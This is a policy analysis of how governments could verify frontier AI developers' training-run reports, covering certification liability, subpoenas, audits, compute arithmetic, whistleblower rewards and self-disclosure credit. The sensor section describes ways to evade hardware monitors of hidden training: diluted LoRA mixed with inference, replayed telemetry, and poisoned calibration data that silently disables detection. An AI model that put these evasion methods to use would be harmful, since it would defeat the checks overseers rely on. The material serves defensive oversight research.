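The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes executives responsible for checking what their companies report. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company must sign each annual and quarterly report and certify that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the controls that bring information to them. A separate criminal provision, 18 U.S.C. 1350, requires them to certify that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who knowingly signs a false certification faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the violation is willful.

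The FRONTIER Act would require the lead auditor and the licensed verifier to sign certifications, but not the developer's own officers. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Models Act* (2024), an early version of SB 1047, would have required developers to certify their compliance every year. Lawmakers removed the bill's threat of perjury charges that August.

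A certification for training runs could be short:

> I am responsible for this company's computing. This report lists every training run above the threshold that the company carried out last quarter or plans for the next six months. My staff counted the operations by the official method. I have checked how they did so, and I know of no error or omission.

If the developer hid a run, the executive certifying its report would have to sign a false statement, refuse to sign or stay ignorant. Refusing would alert the agency. Staying ignorant would be risky, because she would have certified that she had checked. She would probably ask the managers below her to sign similar statements, which would give more people a reason to object. The signer should be the executive who controls the chips, since a chief executive could more plausibly claim not to understand the figures.

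An unclear reporting rule can also defeat a charge of false certification. The court in *Harra* overturned the three false-certification convictions of Wilmington Trust's former chief financial officer along with the others.

### Did certification make financial reports more honest?

*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies' use of accounting estimates to raise their reported profits increased until 2002 and then fell. But companies also began to manipulate their actual profits more, for example by cutting research spending to meet a target. AI developers might respond similarly, by reporting honestly but redesigning their training to stay under the reporting threshold.

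The study cannot isolate the effect of the signatures, because the same Act also created a new audit regulator and required checks on internal controls. Investors seem to have put little value on the signatures alone. In the summer of 2002, regulators ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to certify their accounts under oath. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no significant market reaction to whether a company certified on time.

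Convictions are also uncertain. At HealthSouth, a hospital company that had inflated its profits for years, a former finance chief pleaded guilty to false certification in 2003, but a jury acquitted the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, of every charge in 2005. Scrushy had argued that his subordinates hid the fraud from him.

Shimshack and Ward found no significant sign of false reporting at the paper mills they studied, though regular inspections may explain this more than the threat of prison does.

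### Objections to criminal penalties

An engineer who makes an honest error in a computing total is not guilty of a crime. Critics argue that these totals are too uncertain to support a criminal charge, which is a good reason to fix the counting method but a weak objection to punishing lies. A developer could also make its good faith easy to prove by recording its method and assumptions before a run starts.

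Fear of prosecution could also make companies report too much. *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (Lobo and Zhou, 2006) found that companies became more cautious in their accounts after 2002. Over-reporting safety incidents does the most harm, so an executive should certify only the list of runs, which is a matter of fact. The law can leave close judgments about incidents to civil enforcement.

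Liability for misleading statements might also encourage AI companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, according to a comment under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The concern is reasonable for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary, but it doesn't apply to mandatory reports, because saying nothing in those is itself a violation.

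The threat of prison might deter talented people from joining AI companies. During the debate over SB 1047, some investors warned that founders could go to jail. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that only a deliberate lie could lead to a perjury charge. That limit addresses most of the worry about convictions, but an investigation can still be frightening and expensive for an innocent person. Requiring a senior executive to certify the report may help junior staff, because the company would find it harder to blame the engineer who prepared the figures.

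An administration could use a criminal investigation to punish a developer it disliked, even without enough evidence to convict. But prosecutors can already open such an investigation under section 1001 whenever a company answers a question from the federal government. A clear counting rule and a record of how the company reached its figure would protect an honest developer better than leaving new criminal penalties out of the reporting law.

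## How can the government check what a developer reports?

A federal agency can usually subpoena a developer's records if Congress has given it that power. Entering a data center is harder, because officials generally need a warrant or the company's consent. The FRONTIER Act and Illinois's SB 315 also provide for outside audits, but these mostly test whether a developer follows safety rules. Neither law requires an auditor to recalculate the size of a training run, though the calculation is fairly simple for anyone who can see the right records.

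### Demanding records

An agency doesn't need evidence of a violation to issue an administrative subpoena. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers refused to give the Labor Department records that would show whether they were following the wage laws. The Supreme Court sided with the department. It required only that Congress had authorized the inquiry, that the documents were relevant to it, and that the demand was not excessive.

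*United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) is closer to AI reporting, because the Federal Trade Commission demanded that salt producers write new reports on how they were obeying a court order. The Court upheld the demand. It said an agency can investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law, if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. An agency with this power could ask every frontier developer for a list of its chips each year without suspecting any of them. A demand for "all documents about AI" would probably be too broad, but a demand for one cluster's job logs from January to March should easily meet this test. The developer also couldn't refuse on the grounds that the logs might incriminate it, since companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination.

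If the developer ignores the subpoena, the government has to go to court, as it would under the Defense Production Act. The judge usually orders the company to explain its refusal, decides based on written arguments, and can narrow the demand. The company can appeal. If it loses and still refuses, fines for contempt can grow quickly. In 2023 a judge fined Twitter $350,000 for handing over data three days late under a criminal search warrant. The fine began at $50,000 a day and doubled daily, so a company that held out for 15 days on the same terms would owe about $1.6 billion. Few developers would defy a judge if they faced fines that large, but they could spend months contesting the subpoena first.

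Unlike section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the FRONTIER Act would not give the Commerce Department subpoena power. The Attorney General could demand documents after suing a developer but would need some evidence to bring the suit. A grand jury could demand them earlier if prosecutors suspected a crime. The lack of subpoena power is a serious gap in a bill that relies on companies to report on themselves, and Congress could fix this by adding a short clause that grants it.

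### Entering a data center

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a business owner was entitled to turn away a federal workplace-safety inspector who had no warrant. But the Court made the warrant easy to get, because a judge can approve an inspection without any sign of a violation if officials chose the business under a neutral plan. An AI agency might plan to visit every cluster above the reporting threshold once every two years, in random order. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the visit can still be a surprise.

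Officials can sometimes inspect a "closely regulated" business without a warrant. *New York v. Burger* (1987) allows this only if the government has a substantial interest, warrantless inspections are necessary, and the statute limits inspectors' discretion well enough to replace a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court noted that it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards.

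AI development probably would not become the fifth closely regulated industry, since a few new reporting laws fall far short of close regulation. It would also be hard to show that inspections without a warrant are necessary. A junkyard can get rid of stolen car parts overnight, but a developer can't move 100,000 networked chips in the time it takes to get a warrant.

Computer logs are much easier to destroy, and *Patel* limits how officials can demand them. Los Angeles had made it a crime for hotels to refuse to show police their guest records on the spot. The Court struck down the rule five to four because hotels could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing punishment. A law that fined developers $1 million a day for refusing an inspector's demand for logs would have the same defect if the fine started at once. Congress could give the developer five days to object,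 require it to preserve the logs in the meantime, and start the fine only if the objection fails. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty for refusing an auditor might also need this change, although a developer could have a weaker objection to an auditor it had hired.

Inspectors inside a data center can count racks and check serial numbers, but they need records to learn what the chips were computing last month. Other companies hold some of the best records. The government can subpoena a utility for electricity bills or a cloud provider for invoices, and under *United States v. Miller* (1976), a case about bank records, the customer generally has no Fourth Amendment ground to object.

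### What do the required audits cover?

| Law or bill | Who checks | What they check | What officials can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | An auditor the developer hires each year | Compliance with the developer's own safety framework | A redacted report, and perhaps the full one |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | A verifier licensed by the Commerce Department | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | A report at least every six months, with supporting materials on request |
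| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | An auditor the developer hires each year | Compliance with the Act, and internal controls | No express right to the unredacted report |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission or experts it appoints | Documents and the model itself | What the Commission requests, including training computation |

The annual auditor under the FRONTIER Act has no reason to count operations if the developer's safety framework doesn't cover counting them. The Illinois audit seems broader. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) both describe it as covering compliance with the whole Act, so an auditor could look for safety incidents that the developer never reported. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it more narrowly, as an audit of the framework requirements. Either way, the auditor wouldn't check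 for unreported training runs, because Illinois doesn't require developers to report them.

Officials may also struggle to get the full audit report. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no Illinois body has an explicit right to the unredacted version, so the attorney general might have to subpoena it. The FRONTIER Act contradicts itself about access. Its general rule on redactions requires the developer to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything it publishes in redacted form, but its audit clause, which a developer would cite to withhold the full report, gives officials access to a redacted one.

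The licensed verifiers would be more useful. They would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. According to the U.S. House of Representatives text, the department could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings or follow up on a significant change in risk. This is the closest the bill comes to an inspection power, and officials could plausibly use it to have a suspicious training run recalculated. But a very large developer would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the department had licensed one with room for new clients, so the duty would never start if no firm qualified.

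The European Commission has the most direct powers. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it request the technical documentation that model providers must keep, including the amount of computation used in training. If the documents are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself and request access to the source code. Testing a finished model can show what it can do but not how much computation its training used, so the document requests are more useful for checking a reported total. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept estimates of training computation accurate to within 30 percent.

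### Recalculating a training run

An auditor can estimate the size of a run by multiplying four numbers:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieved. Suppose a developer used 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, at 40 percent utilization for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. The run performed about 3.1 × 10^26 operations, three times the usual reporting threshold.

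To hide this run by changing one number, the developer would have to claim a utilization below 13 percent, which any engineer would question. Small changes to all four numbers are harder to notice. If the developer understated each by a quarter, the total would fall to 9.8 × 10^25, just under the threshold. An auditor therefore has to check all four numbers.

| Factor | Records that check it | How they can mislead |
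|---|---|---|
| Chips | Purchase invoices, serial numbers, network maps | An affiliate may hold some of the chips, and inventories include spares |
| Operations per second | Manufacturer's specifications, training settings | A chip's speed depends on the number format |
| Utilization | Logs of tokens processed per second, power readings | Averages may include idle time, and repeated calculations may be left out |
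| Time | Scheduler logs (records of which job ran on which chips), cloud bills | Staff may mislabel or delete a job, and a customer may pay for reserved chips it didn't use |

The number format can make a large difference to the total a developer reports. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists peak speeds for Nvidia's A100 chip ranging from 19.5 trillion operations per second in a 32-bit format to 624 trillion in an 8-bit one. The 16-bit speed is 312 trillion, so a developer that trained in 8 bits but used the 16-bit speed in its report would halve the total.

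An honest developer's reported total can still differ from the number of operations its chips performed. Chips often redo some operations during training because this takes less memory than storing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. At the same ratio, a run reported at 8 × 10^25 would have used 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the American threshold. The law therefore has to specify which figure counts.

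Electricity bills are a good check on the whole calculation, because they come from a utility with no reason to help the developer. 100,000 chips drawing 700 watts each use about 151 gigawatt-hours in 90 days, not counting cooling. A developer that claimed its cluster had been mostly idle could not explain a bill that size. But it could claim the chips were answering customers' questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power use alone can't separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

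The auditor can also estimate the training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. At six operations per parameter for each token, a model with two trillion parameters trained on 26 trillion tokens needs about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If the developer's hardware records give half that, either those records or the records of model size and training data are wrong. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the auditor should count only the ones in use.

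These methods test reported runs. To look for unreported ones, an auditor can account for all the time on the developer's chips. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. If the auditor confirms that other work used more than about 68 percent of the cluster's time, too little remains for a reportable run at that utilization. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting, and suggest rerunning some of the logged jobs to check the operator's description of them. The method works only for clusters the auditor knows about, which is a strong reason to require reports on clusters as well as runs.

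### Can sensors catch a hidden run?

Staff can falsify logs, so researchers have been testing whether physical measurements can reveal what a chip is doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), by Rahman and Tajdari, uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including temperature and power draw, taken once a second. Their software averaged about 98 percent accuracy across 20 types of disguised training. Its detection rate fell to 43 percent in the hardest case, where the operator trained a small set of added parameters (a method called LoRA) and mixed the updates in with inference, the ordinary use of a finished model. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so a cheating developer could replay old ones.

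An auditor's own sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen. They then disguised the training in four ways. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, without having seen the one being tested. It caught the fourth, diluted LoRA, 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip in power at each update raised that to at least 98 percent.

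The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. A large run slowed by that much would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours, so hiding a $1 billion run would add roughly $400 million to $2.3 billion to its cost. Even a sensor that a developer could fool might therefore remove much of the gain from hiding a run.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different approach on the same type of chip. The monitor recorded the current during the work an operator had declared, then flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of hidden training. It detected at least 99.9 percent of five-second samples of training and all 188 training episodes hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

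The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time, so the rate on a busy chip is uncertain. At one alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so auditors would have to look for patterns across many chips. An operator could also sabotage the monitor by adding training samples to the recordings used to set its alarm level. When Kimpson added 18 such samples to the original 340, the monitor stopped detecting any hidden runs of one type and gave no sign that it had failed. Inspectors would need to supervise those recordings and test the monitor with hidden training of their own.

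A power meter is less useful for measuring how much computation took place, because the energy an operation uses depends on the number format and even on the numbers themselves. Kimpson and colleagues estimated the most hidden work a power meter could miss, as a share of what the chip could do in the declared format. On A100 chips, this was 116 percent in the worst case. The figure can exceed 100 because the hidden work may use a faster format. They also found a way to hide at least 41 percent in practice. Under the strictest conditions, which included repeating the declared work, the maximum fell to 5.9 percent.

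If those shares held for the 100,000-chip cluster over 90 days, a meter alone could miss up to 9 × 10^26 operations, nine times the reporting threshold. Under the strictest conditions it could miss only about 4.6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

None of these studies tested a real training cluster, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. Sensors would matter most in a treaty between countries that can't search each other's files. Within the United States, the government can subpoena invoices and question the engineers, which should be cheaper and more reliable than sensors for now.

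### Objections to audits and inspections

Auditors may go easy on a developer that chooses and pays them. The FRONTIER Act bans financial interests between auditor and developer and bars payments that depend on the result, and Illinois has a similar ban on financial interests, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But an auditor who reports problems can still lose next year's contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests this pressure affects what auditors report. Auditors hired by the plants routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. When auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked afterward, they reported more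 truthfully, and the plants polluted less. Congress could have the Commerce Department assign auditors in the same way and charge developers for the cost.

The bill's licensed verifiers could lose their licenses if they missed serious problems, which gives them a reason to be strict. But they would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had caused death or serious injury through willful misconduct. That protection might attract more firms to the work, but it also gives them less reason to be careful.

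Developers also worry about trade secrets. Checking the size of a run requires chip counts, job times and training settings, but rarely the model's weights or training data, so an auditor can do most of the checking without seeing the most valuable secrets. Federal employees who leak trade secrets already face criminal penalties. The FRONTIER Act would exempt the licensed verifiers' reports from public-records requests, and extending that exemption to annual audits and incident reports would cost the government nothing. Without the extension, those documents would have to rely on the general protection for confidential business information.

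The security objection is stronger, because a government database of cluster locations and training methods would be an obvious target for foreign spies. But officials don't need to hold most of this material. The bill already lets large developers require auditors to read sensitive records on site. A law could also require each developer to file a cryptographic hash of its logs every quarter. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The logs could then stay with the developer, and an auditor could still detect later tampering, though not logs that were false from the start.

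The agency may not have enough staff who understand training runs, but it would have few companies to check. If ten developers each filed four reports a year, and two people spent two weeks checking each one, the work would take three or four full-time employees. Hiring them is the harder part because developers can pay far more. The registration fees in the FRONTIER Act would cover only the cost of registration, so Congress would have to fund the inspectors separately. Licensed verifiers could do much of the detailed work, but the agency would still need a few experts of its own to recognize a poor assessment.

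## Do rewards for whistleblowers and credit for self-disclosure bring violations to light?

The cheapest way for the government to learn about a hidden training run is for someone who worked on it to come forward. Rewards have led insiders to do this in health care and securities cases, but a reward is usually a share of the fine, so California's $1 million maximum fine would fund only a small one. A company can also report itself, but it has a financial reason to do so only if confessing would cost less than the penalty it expects for staying silent. It is more likely to see confessing as the less costly choice if it fears that an employee will report the violation first.

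### Who can speak up in California?

California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of law to a government agency, or to someone at the company with authority over them or over the problem. This covers violations of SB 53, such as a developer's failure to report a safety incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that SB 53 also protects a smaller group, "covered employees", when they report dangers even when no law has been broken. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear whether the term includes, say, a security engineer.

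A covered employee can take a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate it. But the danger must be specific and substantial and come from a catastrophic risk, which has the same high threshold of casualties or damage as in SB 53's incident rules. The Institute for Law & AI worries that this threshold will discourage reporting, since nobody can calculate the harm from a new kind of AI system with much confidence.

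These rules leave a gap for training runs. SB 53 doesn't require developers to give notice of a run, so an engineer who tells the attorney general about a secret one isn't reporting a violation of SB 53. She is protected only if she is a covered employee and has reasonable cause to think the run is catastrophically dangerous. If Congress required notice, California's general whistleblower statute would mostly close this gap, because it also protects employees who report violations of federal law.

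Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the developer must give the whistleblower monthly updates and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except any accused of wrongdoing. Employees can use the channel in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. Someone with an honest hunch could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired them.

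California doesn't offer whistleblowers a reward, but an employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, a court order and attorney's fees. Once she shows that her report contributed to the company's decision, the company has to prove that it would have made the same decision without it. The state can also fine the company up to $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking SB 53's reporting rules.

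Contractors have none of these protections. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. This was a serious mistake, because developers often hire contractors to red-team their models and run safety evaluations, and a contractor who maintains the chips may know a cluster's real size better than most employees. A contractor who worked full-time for one developer for years might persuade a court that she was an employee, but few people would risk their careers on that argument. New York's general whistleblower law does cover contractors.

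### The federal proposals

Congress has several bills that would protect or pay insiders, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who could use it | What they could report | Reward | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, security weaknesses, and failures to deal with serious public dangers | None | In a Senate committee in July 2026 |
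| Great American AI Act, section 113 | Same | Violations of federal law on AI | None | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Almost anyone, including foreign citizens | Violations of export controls | 10 to 30 percent of the fine collected | Passed the Senate in May 2026 |

Remedies for retaliation are nearly the same in the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft by Obernolte and Trahan. A worker who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if the department hadn't decided the case within 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back and double back pay. Companies couldn't use a contract to waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration. That matters because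 AI companies have allegedly used severance and nondisclosure agreements that discourage staff from talking to the government, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

The Senate bill is broader because it would also protect a worker who reports a serious danger that breaks no law. Either would cover a worker who reports a missed training report, once a federal law required that report. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists the Senate bill as still in the committee it was sent to when Grassley introduced it in May 2025.

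The FRONTIER Act turned one part of the U.S. House draft into a bill. It would let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, but because it covers only incidents, it would not be much use to someone reporting a hidden training run. Officials would have to review every report from a developer, while the House text provides only that they "may" review one from the public, which would include a warning from a developer's own engineer. Congress should change "may" to "shall", at least for reports from people who work for a developer.

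The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act is the only one of these proposals that would pay for information. The Senate passed it unanimously, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), and a House committee had already approved a companion bill in April. In November, members of both parties were trying to pass three other chip bills through the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The reward program could become law the same way.

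Even if Congress enacts it, the program would cover only violations of the export-control statute. Someone who reported a breach of a rule like the one BIS proposed in 2024, which relied on a different statute, would get no reward. To change that, Congress would have to put the AI reporting duty in the export-control statute or create a separate reward.

### What would a tip be worth?

The SEC has run the best-known American reward program since Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. If original information from a whistleblower leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays 10 to 30 percent of what it collects. The chip bill uses the same percentages but sets no minimum fine for an award, according to the text in the Congressional Record (2026). Under the bill, the Commerce Department "may" pay an award, so an insider couldn't be certain of getting one.

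| Fine collected | Reward at 10% | Reward at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (the most California can seek for one violation) | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| $180 million (180 days at the FRONTIER Act's maximum) | $18 million | $54 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million |

Under the SEC's rule, the reward in the first row would be zero, because the fine is exactly $1 million and rewards require a fine of more than that. A tip that led to Seagate's $300 million fine would have earned $30 million to $90 million.

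A reward of $300,000 is small compared with what an AI engineer could lose by reporting her employer. Suppose she earns $500,000 a year and expects to be out of work for three years afterward, losing $1.5 million. If there is a 50 percent chance that the government collects a fine, her expected reward from a $1 million penalty is at most $150,000. To cover her loss, the fine would have to exceed $10 million if she received 30 percent of it, or $30 million if she received 10 percent. If she also stood to lose $5 million in company shares, the fine would have to exceed about $43 million even at 30 percent. Double back pay would help, but she would have to win a lawsuit first.

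Very large fines can lead to larger whistleblower awards than are needed. Nearly all people who would report a crime for $300 million would also report it for $20 million. Congress could cap each award at around $20 million and spend the rest on inspectors.

### Do rewards bring out insiders?

The best-known evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), a study by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care but only 14 percent in other industries. Health care companies get much of their money from the government, and the False Claims Act gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole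 gap.

In the same study, 82 percent of the employees whose names became public said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities, which shows why whistleblowers need to be paid.

Research on the SEC program suggests that rewards also prevent violations. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards with companies that already faced similar rewards under state law. They found that the new program reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 percent. The *Issue Brief* from IAPS, a research group that supports the chip bill, credits the SEC program with helping to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. That figure is less informative because the SEC would have discovered some of those violations without a tip.

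Employees of AI developers may respond differently to rewards. Many are already rich, and some would report a dangerous run without any reward. For them, protection from retaliation and a clear place to report may matter more than money. But an engineer who helped to hide a run probably doesn't think of herself as a whistleblower, and a large reward could persuade her to report.

### Would officials drown in bad tips?

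The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year, and more than 14,000 of them came from two people. An AI office with a handful of staff couldn't read that many, but it could easily block two people. The chip bill would let the Commerce Department block anyone who had repeatedly sent in reports that weren't credible, and it would allow awards only for information submitted under penalty of perjury.

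A false tip earns nothing unless the government collects a fine, so larger rewards should mostly attract people with real evidence. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, supports this. They studied False Claims Act cases after court rulings changed how much whistleblowers could expect to receive. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them. A larger share also ended in settlements. If the extra cases had been mostly baseless, both shares should have fallen.

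A more serious problem is that an insider may wait. If the maximum penalty grows by $1 million a day, a 30 percent reward is worth up to $9 million after 30 days and up to $54 million after 180. The engineer would earn more by saying nothing until the run was over, when her information would be much less useful. The chip bill lists timeliness among the factors that determine an award, but the award can vary only between 10 and 30 percent, which isn't enough to offset a sixfold increase in the fine. An AI law should base the reward on the penalty as it stood a week or two after the insider learned of the violation.

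Officials could also be too slow. The chip bill gives the Commerce Department 60 days to decide whether a tip is credible, and a reportable training run can be over in 30 days. The deadline should be a few days for tips about a run still in progress.

The chip bill normally excludes compliance staff from awards, because they might otherwise save up violations to report to the government instead of correcting them. They can still receive an award if 120 days have passed since they told the company, or if they reasonably believed the company was obstructing an investigation. The bill does not expressly exclude people who took part in the violation. An AI law should exclude whoever ordered the concealment, but it should still pay the junior engineers who carried it out, since they may be the only witnesses.

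### When does it pay a company to confess?

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the economics of self-reporting in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). A company that hides a violation expects to pay the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. If the government charges slightly less than that for confessed violations, the company will confess. The government saves the cost of an investigation, and breaking the law becomes barely more attractive than before, because the company pays about the same on average either way.

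In general, the discount for self-disclosure has to be larger than the company's chance of getting away with the violation. If the fine is $2 billion and the chance of detection is 25 percent, staying silent costs $500 million on average, so a company should prefer to confess if an 80 percent discount cuts the fine to $400 million. A 50 percent discount wouldn't work, because the company would pay $1 billion for certain.

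| Chance of detection | Smallest discount that makes confession cheaper |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 90% |
| 25% | More than 75% |
| 50% | More than 50% |
| 90% | More than 10% |

Consider­ing the FRONTIER Act's daily penalty, a developer that is 200 days late and has a 25 percent chance of detection would expect to pay less by filing now than by waiting another 100 days only if self-disclosure cut its penalty by more than 62.5 percent.

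A discount for confessing can be too generous. If hiding a run is worth $450 million to a company and the reduced fine is $400 million, the company can plan to hide the run, release the model, confess, and keep $50 million. The reduced fine therefore has to be higher than the gain from hiding the run and lower than the expected penalty for staying silent. The expected penalty in this example is $500 million, so if the gain is at least that large, no discount will work until the government raises the full fine or the chance of detection. Under a $1 million cap, the expected penalty is only $250,000, so a discount can encourage companies to correct paperwork but can't do much to stop them from hiding a valuable run.

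### How federal agencies reward disclosure

BIS, the Justice Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) all give credit for voluntary self-disclosure, but on quite different terms.

| Agency | Credit | Timing | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Cuts the starting penalty roughly in half | Full account normally due within 180 days of the first notice | The government already had the same information |
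| Justice Department (criminal cases) | Normally no prosecution if the company also cooperates and fixes the problem; up to 75% off the fine for some that fall just short | Reasonably prompt | The government was about to find out, or the company already had a duty to disclose the misconduct |
| EPA | Waives all of the punitive part of the penalty, or 75% if the company didn't find the violation through a systematic audit | Within 21 days of discovery, and normally fixed within 60 | Repeat violations, serious harm, and violations found through monitoring the law requires |

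BIS's discount for self-disclosure would be too small to persuade a company to disclose a hidden training run unless the company thought it was more likely than not to be caught. Since 2024, however, BIS's guidelines have treated deliberately not disclosing a significant violation as a reason for a higher penalty. This raises the penalty for concealment without lowering it for companies that disclose, which is useful when the gain from a violation is large.

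The Justice Department's self-disclosure policy is the most generous, and since March 2026 it has covered nearly all the department's corporate criminal cases. But it excludes misconduct that a company already had to disclose, which would be a serious problem in an AI law. A developer that misses a training report has broken a duty to disclose, so an agency that copied this rule unchanged might never be able to give credit.

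The EPA's approach is the best model because the agency can still recover whatever a company gained from the violation. A company therefore can't profit by planning to break the law and disclose it later, no matter how much the rest of the penalty is reduced.

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the EPA policy if they had recently faced enforcement measures, and if they had immunity for what they disclosed. So reduced penalties seem to work best when a company also has reason to expect an inspection. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that the violations companies disclosed were mostly minor and more often concerned paperwork than pollution. This suggests that disclosure credit for AI companies would reveal many late forms and honest miscounts, but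 far fewer deliberately hidden training runs.

### Credit for a compliance program

The federal sentencing guidelines also reduce the fine for a convicted company that had an effective program to prevent violations. A company starts with five points. It gains points if senior staff took part, loses three for an effective program, and loses five if it promptly reports itself, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility. The court then multiplies a base fine by a number from a range that depends on the total. The table uses a base fine of $100 million and a developer with 2,000 employees.

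| Situation | Points | Fine range |
|---|---|---|
| A senior executive took part, no program | 9 | $180 million to $360 million |
| No senior involvement, no program | 5 | $100 million to $200 million |
| No senior involvement, effective program | 2 | $40 million to $80 million |
| The same, plus self-reporting and full cooperation | −3 | $5 million to $20 million |

Courts almost never give companies sentencing credit for a compliance program. The U.S. Sentencing Commission found that 11 of the 4,946 organizations sentenced between 1992 and 2021 received it. This may be because prosecutors don't charge companies that have good programs, but judges also have reason to doubt a program that failed to stop a crime. A company loses the credit if it unreasonably delays reporting the offense.

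These rules apply only after a criminal conviction, so a civil reporting law would need its own version. Under an effective program for training runs, the developer would keep a list of its chips, count operations automatically, and alert a named executive when a run passed, say, 8 × 10^25 operations. An inspector could test that alert in an afternoon. The credit should apply to miscounts the program fails to catch, but not to concealment by the people who run it.

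### A rule for late training reports

A report should count as voluntary if the developer files it before hearing from officials about that run or cluster, even though the law already required the report. A routine question that the agency sends to every developer shouldn't disqualify anyone, since the developer can still answer it honestly.

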